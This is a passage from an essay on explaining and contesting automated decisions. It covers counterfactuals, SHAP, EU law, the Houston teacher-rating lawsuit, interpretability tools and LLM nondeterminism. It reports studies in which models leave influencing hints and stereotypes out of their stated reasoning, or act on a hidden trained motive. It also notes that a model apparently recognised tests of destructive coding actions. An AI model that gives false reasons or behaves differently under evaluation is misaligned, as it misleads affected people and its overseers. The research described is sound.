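Here x₀ is the person's data, v is the change to it, ‖v‖ is the size of that change, and c is the model's decision. The software looks for the smallest change that leads to a different decision.

For example, in the toy network that scored job applicants, an applicant with six years of experience and two years out of work scores 2.75 and needs 3. Either two months less out of work or four months more experience would bring the score to exactly 3. The smallest change that would do so is about 24 more days of experience combined with 49 fewer days out of work.

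Which change is smallest depends on how the engineer measures distance. In years, the two-month change in time out of work is smaller than the four-month change in experience. But suppose experience typically varies by ten years between applicants, and time out of work by only two. Engineers commonly divide each change by its typical variation, which here gives 0.033 for the four months and 0.083 for the two months. The smallest change to a single input is now more experience, so the advice changes even though the model and the applicant are the same.

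Finding the smallest change can also be difficult. For the second applicant in that example, with four years out of work, small changes don't affect the score, so a program that follows the score's slope has no direction to follow. This applicant would need to have spent two years and two months less out of work. That is easy to work out with two inputs, but with hundreds of inputs and a large network, programs usually try many altered copies of the applicant's data and keep a good one. The change they find works and is fairly small, but it may not be the smallest.

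Paragraph 62 doesn't specify which changes a company should report, or require them to be the smallest possible. If CK's score depended on her address, "you would have passed at a different address" could satisfy the paragraph. She couldn't reasonably be expected to move for a phone contract, but she might well want to object.

### What an explanation reveals about the model

People use explanations to draw conclusions about other cases. Someone who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been out of work for two months less will assume that three months less would have worked too. Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation supports such conclusions.

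Their definition starts with what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Many trees would have produced this person's result, and the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. Suppose we draw a group of other people at random and list every combination of results that the trees could have given them before any were ruled out. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a group for which the remaining trees cannot produce every combination on the list. Otherwise it is uninformative.

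They prove results for four kinds of explanation: gradients, anchors, Shapley values (computed here in the SHAP form) and counterfactuals. A gradient gives the slope of the score for each input. An anchor is a rule, such as "people with an income below 20,000 and a missed payment are refused", together with the share of cases in which it holds.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
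|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, meaning one with a slope at every point | The slope has a known limit and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor that holds in fewer than 100% of cases | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee that it is the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the score can't change faster than a known rate and the company reports the counterfactual's score |

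The proofs of the negative results share an idea: a sufficiently complex model can match the explanation in a tiny region and give any output elsewhere. For example, adding wiggles too small to see to a straight line keeps its overall direction but can make the slope at any one point almost anything, so that slope gives no information about the rest of the line. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its results for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put the others in this group in tiny separate boxes and give them any results. SHAP fails even for an additive model, usually its best case, if each part of the model can be a tree of any depth.

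Limits on complexity remove this freedom. A decision tree with at most three questions in a row has at most eight outcomes. The applicant's own result uses one, so the tree can still give seven other people any seven results. A counterfactual uses another and leaves enough for only six, so the recipient has learned a little from it.

Two kinds of explanation are informative without any such limit. If an anchor holds in 100% of cases, everyone it covers gets the same result. If a counterfactual is certain to be the nearest, everyone closer to the applicant gets the applicant's result. Günther and colleagues note that, in practice, programs don't guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest.

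The negative results still hold if a customer group pools any finite number of its members' explanations (for anchors, provided that the rules do not overlap).

These theorems set a very low bar, so failing it is serious even though passing it proves little. Günther and colleagues describe being informative as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their results cover only data in tables and conclusions that are certain, leaving open whether someone could draw probable ones. A trained neural network isn't an arbitrary function, and an engineer who knows how such networks usually behave may learn a lot from a counterfactual, but CK doesn't have that knowledge. A company could help by telling her how far the explanation holds, for example that anyone with otherwise the same data who had spent at least two months less out of work would also pass.

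Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, derives a related limit from the length of computer programs. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model, and measures a program's complexity by the length of its shortest version. A simpler explanation must differ from the model on some input, because a program that matched the model on every input would be a version of the model and therefore equally complex. But Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region of inputs. This again suggests that companies should say where an explanation stops being valid.

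Reviews that assess explanation methods against EU law tend to address other questions. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then weighted each property by how strongly they judged each article of the AI Act to require it. For Article 86, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors at 0.68. Their formula gives 0.67 to DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, and 0.40 to LIME. DiCE got the top mark for citing only inputs that matter, but the bottom mark for stability because it can return different counterfactuals each time it runs.

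These scores quantify expert opinion. ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers revised every one, and they warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Article 86 requires only "clear and meaningful" explanations. SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness are also compatible with the theorems, because a Shapley value can be a correct share of one applicant's score without being a reliable guide to anyone else's. A high rating does little to help CK find out whether the firm misjudged her.

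### Changing the result or contesting it

A refused applicant can accept the decision and try to do better next time, which researchers call recourse, or argue that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that explanation methods can help with recourse but provide too little evidence to overturn a decision.

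They distinguish two ways for a decision to be wrong by the company's own standards. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. If an applicant's true data imply a 95% chance but the model estimates 60%, the bank has misjudged the data. Another applicant's data may correctly imply 80%, so the bank follows its rule and refuses them, although they would have repaid. Nobody can observe repayment in advance, so this second kind of error is much harder to prove.

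A counterfactual proves neither. The job applicant in the toy example could object that two months out of work should make no difference. If that is right, the model has made a mistake about one of two nearly identical people, but the mistake may have been to interview the other person. A sharp difference is also sometimes justified, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old but not to a 17-year-old. LIME has a similar weakness. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, the model is probably wrong about some similar application, but most models make some errors. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the applicant's intuition is correct, these conflicts only establish an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

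They propose three kinds of evidence that would be enough:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant shows that the company used an incorrect figure and that the correct one reverses the decision. For this they need to see their data and run the model with corrected values.
- **New evidence.** The applicant supplies relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.
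- **Disagreement among equally good models.** If models that the company had no reason to prefer would have decided differently, its choice of model may have decided the case.

They think the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three. It lets people express their point of view, which could include new evidence, and under one of its recitals, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Companies could object that running extra models, answering queries and reading every submission would be expensive and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that the right to contest is close to meaningless without these measures, and that a company unable to support it should perhaps not automate the decision.

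CK's case supports their emphasis on data. A counterfactual about the "equal weighting" score would have been useless to her, because she had passed by that score. She needed the profile the operator actually used, which her right of access covers.

Huang and Grote (2026) defend a weaker standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They think information helps someone contest a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove that the company should reverse the decision. By this standard, some counterfactuals are very useful. "If you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" is a strong reason for a review, even if the applicant had weaknesses and a smaller change to something else would also have led to an interview.

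This disagrees with Freiesleben and colleagues less than it seems to. They deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a model has judged someone inaccurately, and they accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a complaint. The two positions differ on how much evidence a person should need to have their case reviewed. If any nearby error were enough, almost everyone would qualify for a review. Huang and Grote avoid this by requiring a serious possibility of error in the person's own case, which a small, unexplained jump in the score may not show.

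The weaker standard may matter less under the GDPR than elsewhere, because a person can ask for human intervention without first producing evidence when a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision. But the person then needs evidence that persuades the reviewer, so the stronger standard applies again.

Huang and Grote are themselves pessimistic about the counterfactuals that companies now provide. A good counterfactual for recourse mentions something the person can change, such as doing another internship, while a discrimination complaint needs one that mentions something they can't, such as race or age. A single counterfactual will rarely do both, and a company that chooses which one to send can choose one that is harmless to itself. Testing each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if only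 her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With ten characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote add that a counterfactual may not reveal an error in the bank's data, such as a wrong debt-to-income ratio. They argue that showing applicants the record is a more reliable way to reveal such errors.

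Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Someone who suspects they were turned down for a job because of a personality test could check whether that was the reason. The number of questions is limited because someone with enough answers could copy the model or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote do not settle how much companies should have to spend on case workers.

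### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks much of this work pursues the wrong goal. Tools like SHAP and LIME help developers find faults, but lawyers who saw their output in Górski's earlier studies were unsure how to interpret it. Górski argues that customers need a justification, meaning the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting these to the decision.

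The argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it. A judge doesn't have to record which neurons fired during a trial, but must give reasons that others can examine, even if a hunch came first. Górski also compares a credit score to expert evidence. A Polish court may rely on an expert but can't just write that the expert decided the case, and a bank likewise shouldn't be able to just say that the score decided an application.

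A justification has a clear advantage over a list of Shapley values because it must include the reason a factor is relevant. A bank that refused someone because of their address would have to defend using addresses at all, and the customer could then dispute the bank's argument as well as its data. A justification also fits the directive's requirement for relevant financial information.

But a good argument for a decision may be unrelated to why the model made it. A bank could find defensible grounds for almost any refusal in a long enough credit history. That would not satisfy the CJEU, which requires an account of the procedure actually applied. Górski accepts that technical tools can help uncover how a model works, and wants a person to turn their results into something the customer can use. The judge analogy is weaker here, because a higher court can check a judge's reasons against the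 law and the evidence without knowing what prompted them. If a model refused CK because of her address, the bank could give her sound reasons about her income, and she would still not learn what she most needed to contest.

Górski suggests that language models could draft these justifications from the customer's file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. That would make clear, confident accounts much easier to produce. But the "equal weighting" explanation was also clear and confident, so someone would still have to check each account against the calculation that produced the refusal.

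## Reasons given by language models and what their inner workings show

A language model could draft the justifications that Górski wants in seconds. Given Ana's file and the word "refused", it will write a paragraph about her income that looks like what the CJEU asks for. Anyone can check that paragraph against the rules if the refusal came from a separate set of rules. But if the language model itself made the decision, the paragraph is accurate only if it matches the model's own computation, which nobody can read directly.

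### How a language model writes a reason

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, often a word or part of one. The network passes all the text so far through its layers and gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When Ana asks why the model refused her, the text so far includes her application and the refusal. The reply is a likely continuation of that text, so it will tend to sound like a plausible reason for refusing her application, whatever caused the refusal.

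When a model explains a decision, some numbers from the computation that produced it are still available, so the model could in principle report on them. But ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the computation. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote, and people who explain loan refusals, for example, write about income. They then reward answers that graders prefer, and a grader who sees only the text can judge whether a reason is plausible but not whether it is the actual reason for the model's decision.

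Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful, because the network computes its answer partly from the written steps. If a problem is too hard to solve in one pass through the layers, the model needs those steps to get it right. But the application is also part of the input, so Ana's address can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

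### Explaining a refusal under written rules

The easier case is when rules make the decision and the model only explains it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 language models on seven rule systems. Three were simplified versions of American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to software. Each model received the rules, a request and the refusal, and by default wrote an explanation of two to four sentences.

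In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home they could live in. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would be refused again because of the house.

This is Ana's problem, and here a program can measure it exactly. The program takes the facts that the explanation cites, tries every other value they could have while leaving the rest of the application unchanged, and checks whether any version gets approved. If none does, changing those facts alone would not help the applicant. Arunkumar V also shows that a single reason is enough exactly when it shares at least one fact with every other reason for the refusal. In one of the software systems, all the reasons involved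 the same missing role, so any one of them was enough. In the other six, no single reason was enough for at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons.

Many explanations failed this test. When a refusal had several reasons and the model gave at least one of them completely and correctly, no change to the cited facts would have led to approval in 37% of cases. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was 79%. The strongest commercial models did much better. Their explanations could lead to approval in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, though the average was 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

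Checking whether the reasons were correct did little to identify the useless explanations. Arunkumar V measured each check by how often it would rate a randomly chosen useful explanation above a useless one, so 0.5 is chance. Checks of correctness scored about 0.49. The language model GPT-6 Luna scored 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were true, and 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

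Asking the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate of 14 of the open models by between 14 and 61 percentage points. In a trial with three small models, asking them to say exactly what the person should change did not help. Computing the reasons with a program and having the model put them into words worked best, bringing the same three models' average success rate to 95%. But that test only measures whether some change to the cited facts would work. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, the specific changes they proposed worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

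Arunkumar V drew the cases evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so the 37% is not an estimate for real benefit offices. The figure also depends on a language model's extraction of the facts cited in each explanation, though in a sample of 200 this led to the same verdict as a human reader's extraction 95% of the time. I still expect the basic problem to occur in practice, because it follows from the rules. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on something the applicant could not reasonably change, such as citizenship. An honest explanation would say so, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

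### When the language model makes the decision

If a language model makes the decision itself, there is no list of rules to check its explanation against. Instead, researchers deliberately introduce something that could influence the decision, then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mention the cues that influence their answers. In some prompts the correct answer to every worked example was option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned them. The team also asked the models questions about two people, with weak evidence about each, and then swapped the evidence between them. The models sometimes picked the person who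 fitted a stereotype both times, each time citing whatever evidence supported that choice. This second result is more worrying for decisions such as hiring, because a model could reject an applicant based on a stereotype and give a plausible but false reason.

Those models were not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that were. They asked each model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured option C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as information obtained through unauthorised access, Claude acknowledged it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

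In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The trained model followed the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings its output mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These experiments may understate how much models reveal when a decision is difficult. A model can use a professor's opinion without writing anything down because the opinion takes no working out, but a difficult decision might force it to write out the important steps. However, Chen and colleagues found that the models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of their two question sets. Newer models may also need the text less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its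 reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that people can learn less about problems from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The written reasoning is still worth keeping because, if it cites Ana's address, the lender has a strong reason to investigate. Ana learns very little if the address isn't mentioned, since the experiments show that models often leave out factors that affected their output.

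### Looking inside the network

Developers choose how to train a network but mostly don't understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these mechanisms. They would like to get the reasons for a network's output from its internal numbers instead of from the text it writes.

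Researchers can start by studying individual neurons, the small calculating units like the one in the toy network. They record which inputs make a neuron fire and try to describe what those inputs have in common. In large networks this often seemed hopeless. For example, one famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

One explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts must share neurons. Suppose two neurons in a hiring model represent three facts about an applicant. Experience makes the first neuron fire at strength 1, and a career gap makes the second fire at 1. Time spent caring for a relative makes both fire at 0.7. An engineer who sees both at 0.7 can't tell whether the applicant cared for a relative or has moderate experience and a moderate gap.

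Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network, which describes the activity of the first as a sum of learned features. It has many features to choose from but should use only a few at a time. In a standard version, training minimises:

‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here a is the list of neuron activities, dᵢ is the pattern of activity for feature i, fᵢ is the strength of that feature, and λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example, both descriptions fit the activity exactly, but the penalty is λ for "carer" and 1.4λ for the mixture, so training favours "carer". This is a sensible guess if applicants rarely have several of these features at once, but it is wrong for someone with moderate experience and a moderate gap, and the explanation tool causes the mistake.

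Finding a feature in the network also doesn't show that the network used it. To test that, researchers switch off a neuron or feature, run the network again and see whether the output changes. In the toy network, switching off the hidden unit lowers the first applicant's score from 2.75 to 2, so the unit contributed 0.75. Large models have too many neurons to try every combination, so researchers also use the slopes of the output to estimate which ones matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to trace chains of neurons, and finds that neurons give as compact an account as the features of sparse autoencoders.

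Switching off one part of the network at a time can miss causes. In a case like Ana's, one part might be enough to cause a refusal based on her income, and another might be enough to cause one based on her missed payment. Switching off either part alone would then leave the refusal unchanged.

The newest approach translates internal activity into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system built from three copies of a language model:

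1. The first copy stays unchanged. Researchers run text through it and record its activity at some point as a list of numbers.
2. The second copy turns those numbers into a written description.
3. The third copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that leaves out important information should make accurate reconstruction harder, so the descriptions become more informative. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper on the method, that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. An invented detail that hardly affects the reconstruction has almost no effect on the reward. In one example, the tool described a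 phrase about a white jacket, but the text contained no such phrase.

The method has still found things that were missing from the models' own text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the translations suggested that the model recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% on real conversations. If these readings are right, auditing a lending model with invented applications could give misleading results, because the model might treat them differently from real ones.

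Anthropic also tried the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors with the translations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that caused it. With other tools, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

Anthropic's researchers read the translations for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring models in use, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if many of its alarms are false, provided that someone investigates them, but a refused applicant needs the particular claim about their own case to be true.

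### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. It estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

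Cammarata thinks that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars similarly detects a V shape that both have.

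The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on what counts as one job, but some evidence from outside Goodfire supports it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about a Gospel, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

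Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such descriptions predict which text makes a neuron fire. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model could then use a description to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that made the neuron fire from random text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the parts studied raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%.

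These results are the best argument for optimism. If most of a network's parts have short descriptions and relatively few matter at any moment, explaining a decision looks like a large but ordinary research task, and AI agents can do much of the work. Researchers can also rerun a decision with one part of the network changed, which they can't do with a human decision-maker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

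Sceptics doubt that understanding individual neurons is enough to explain a decision. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that the Qwen result relied on keeping the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token. For an application of 1,000 tokens, that is 320,000 neuron activities in every layer, and someone could know what each one means and still not know why the model refused the applicant. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

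A small rise in average error can also hide large changes in rare cases, which is a problem for anyone with an unusual application. And it is much easier to tell the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text than to predict the neuron's effect on a close decision.

Other researchers are harsher. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. Researchers can recognise a neuron's function while almost all of the computation it takes part in remains unexplained. To explain why a model made a decision, they would need to explain that computation.

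Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models fully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and co-authors at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes this partly to the urgent need to investigate misbehaving models, so the change doesn't prove that full explanation is impossible. But given these shifts, a lender would be unwise to plan on having a full explanation soon.

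### What Ana's lender would have to show

Suppose Ana's lender uses a language model to decide on her loan application and tells her the reason for the decision was her income. She suspects it was her address. European law entitles her to an account of the procedure actually applied, so the lender wants to use an interpretability tool to support the reason it gave.

Ana's lender would first need to know how often the tool is wrong about single decisions. Researchers could measure this by training models to refuse people for known reasons and checking whether the tool identifies those reasons. The hidden-motive experiment is a test of this general kind. Finding an unknown motive is harder than checking whether an address mattered, so the lender might do better than 15%, but it can't assume so. It would also need to know the rate of false alarms, because a tool that reported the address as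 a reason in every case would never miss a case where the address mattered.

Ana's dispute is also partly about whether her address affected the decision, which the lender denies. Evidence that her income affected it doesn't rule out an effect of her address. The lender could switch off every neuron it finds that represents addresses and show that the model still refuses her, but it might have missed some, or her income and address might each have been enough for a refusal. An address can also affect the decision through a neuron whose description mentions only, say, local schools. Ruling out any effect of her address requires a nearly complete account of the decision, and current tools are weakest at providing one.

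Someone other than the lender also has to be able to check the result. Anthropic has released its translation code, along with trained versions for several open models, so an independent expert could examine a lender that used one of those models. A lender that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't see its internal activity and would have to rely on the developer. Even a correct finding about neurons would need rewriting before Ana could use it.

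None of the uses that Anthropic describes involves giving a refused applicant a reason or settling a claim in court. Its researchers have used the translations to check models before release and to find the training data behind a model's tendency to reply in the wrong language. They also use interpretability to investigate incidents, including ones in which Claude models got into real companies' computer systems. The incident reports come closest to evidence for outsiders because Anthropic publishes them.

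For now, the lender can test Ana's suspicion more simply by changing the address on her application and running the model again. If the decision changes, her address mattered, regardless of the written reason. If it doesn't, the lender should try changing her address and income together, in case either one alone was enough for a refusal, and look for other details that reveal where she lives. Interpretability tools could help identify which details to change. The lender would need to run each version many times, though, because a language model may give different answers to the same application.

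## Getting the same answer twice: Houston's teacher ratings and language models

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a score from a conventional statistical model, not deep learning. Teachers could lose their jobs over the score but could not check it by recalculating it. The lawsuit that followed was about whether a public employer may rely on a result that the employee can't check.

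The software company SAS produced the scores with a system called EVAAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the system compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five ratings. For several years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that the Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

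SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The district admitted that no teacher could reproduce a score. The teachers' expert witness couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

### Why the teachers had to be able to check

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, an American state can't take someone's property without a fair procedure, and a teacher's contract can count as property. The state must tell teachers facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for them to show any error in it. The court noted that a typing mistake or a bug in the program could make a score wrong, and a teacher who couldn't recompute the score had no way to find either.

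The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. They couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough. The Houston teachers had also received general descriptions of EVAAS. The court thought their case was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine while experts still disputed whether scores like these measured good teaching.

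Correcting an error was also difficult. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate just one score. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. This can happen whenever a score compares one teacher with others. Suppose three classes improve by 2, 5 and 8 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of 5. The scores are −3, 0 and +3. If the 8 was a typing mistake for 5, correcting it lowers the average to 4 and changes the scores to −2, +1 and +1. The first two teachers' scores rise even though their own classes' results are the same.

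With thousands of teachers, correcting one score would normally change the others very little. But the district calculated scores to two decimal places, and a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, so a small change could still alter a rating. The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between those two scores. The court concluded that the accuracy of one score depended on the accuracy of all of them, so a teacher would need everyone's data to verify their own score.

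The district objected that the Constitution does not require SAS to give away its trade secrets. The court agreed, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy without disclosing the secrets. It also rejected the argument that the score was only one factor in a dismissal hearing, because the district itself used the score to define which teachers were ineffective.

The court refused to rule for the district without a trial on the teachers' claim about fair procedure, but it ruled for the district on their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So the court required very little grounding in theory, but much more of an opportunity for teachers to check the arithmetic.

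The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to a union announcement reprinted by Ravitch (2017). AFT, a national teachers' union, reported that the district also agreed to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The court's decision has limited reach because it came from a single trial-level judge and the Fourteenth Amendment binds governments, not private employers or banks.

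No independent party could reproduce the teachers' scores. SAS could presumably have rerun its program on the same data and got the same scores, but a company that uses a language model may not be able to repeat its own results.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model's token probabilities come from scores. If z is a token's score, its probability is:

p = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

The sum runs over the scores z′ of all possible tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the leading token. Suppose Ana's lender asks a model for a one-word decision, and the model gives "refuse" a score of 2 and "approve" a score of 1, with everything else negligible. The probabilities are:

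| Temperature | "Refuse" | "Approve" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Because the software picks at random, Ana has a 61% chance of at least one approval if she submits the same application three times at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the software skips the formula and always takes the token with the highest score.

A company can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random draws, so that the draws are the same every time. But companies that rent a model over the internet don't always get these controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. When OpenAI's GPT-5 models stopped accepting the setting, one healthcare developer complained in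 the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that limiting how much answers varied had been a useful control on clinical risk.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the top-scoring token. The cause is rounding. Each score comes from very long sums, and computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total.

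Imagine a chip that keeps three significant digits. The score for "refuse" is the sum of 1,000 and seven 4s, and the score for "approve" is 1,010.

- **One core adds everything in order.** 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which the chip rounds to 1,000. The same happens with every other 4, so the total is 1,000 and "approve" wins.
- **Two cores add four numbers each.** The first adds 1,000 and three 4s and gets 1,000. The second adds four 4s and gets 16. Together they make 1,016, which the chip rounds to 1,020, and "refuse" wins.

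The exact total is 1,028. Neither order produces it, but each order produces the same wrong total every time.

The order depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch to use their chips efficiently. Each core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software often splits each sum between several of them. With the numbers above, Ana would get a loan when the server is busy and be refused when it is quiet.

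Horace He and colleagues showed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the variation mostly doesn't come from parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers often assumed. The same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. But Ana's lender doesn't control what other customers send. Her position is a little like that of the Houston teachers, whose scores could change because of someone else's data, except that only the amount of other traffic affects her result, not its content.

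Besides batch size, answers can vary because a server processes a long application in pieces or reuses stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to hold across the whole system, because fixing the arithmetic doesn't help if the server feeds it different inputs. The number and type of chips can matter too, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

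Real chips usually round much more finely than in the example, so the order matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. But near-ties do occur in long answers, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with other traffic. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first differing token, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

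This creates a tradeoff for lenders. A model that writes out its reasoning before deciding gives an auditor more to read, but it also passes through many more near-ties than a model that replies with one word.

### How often the answer changes

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

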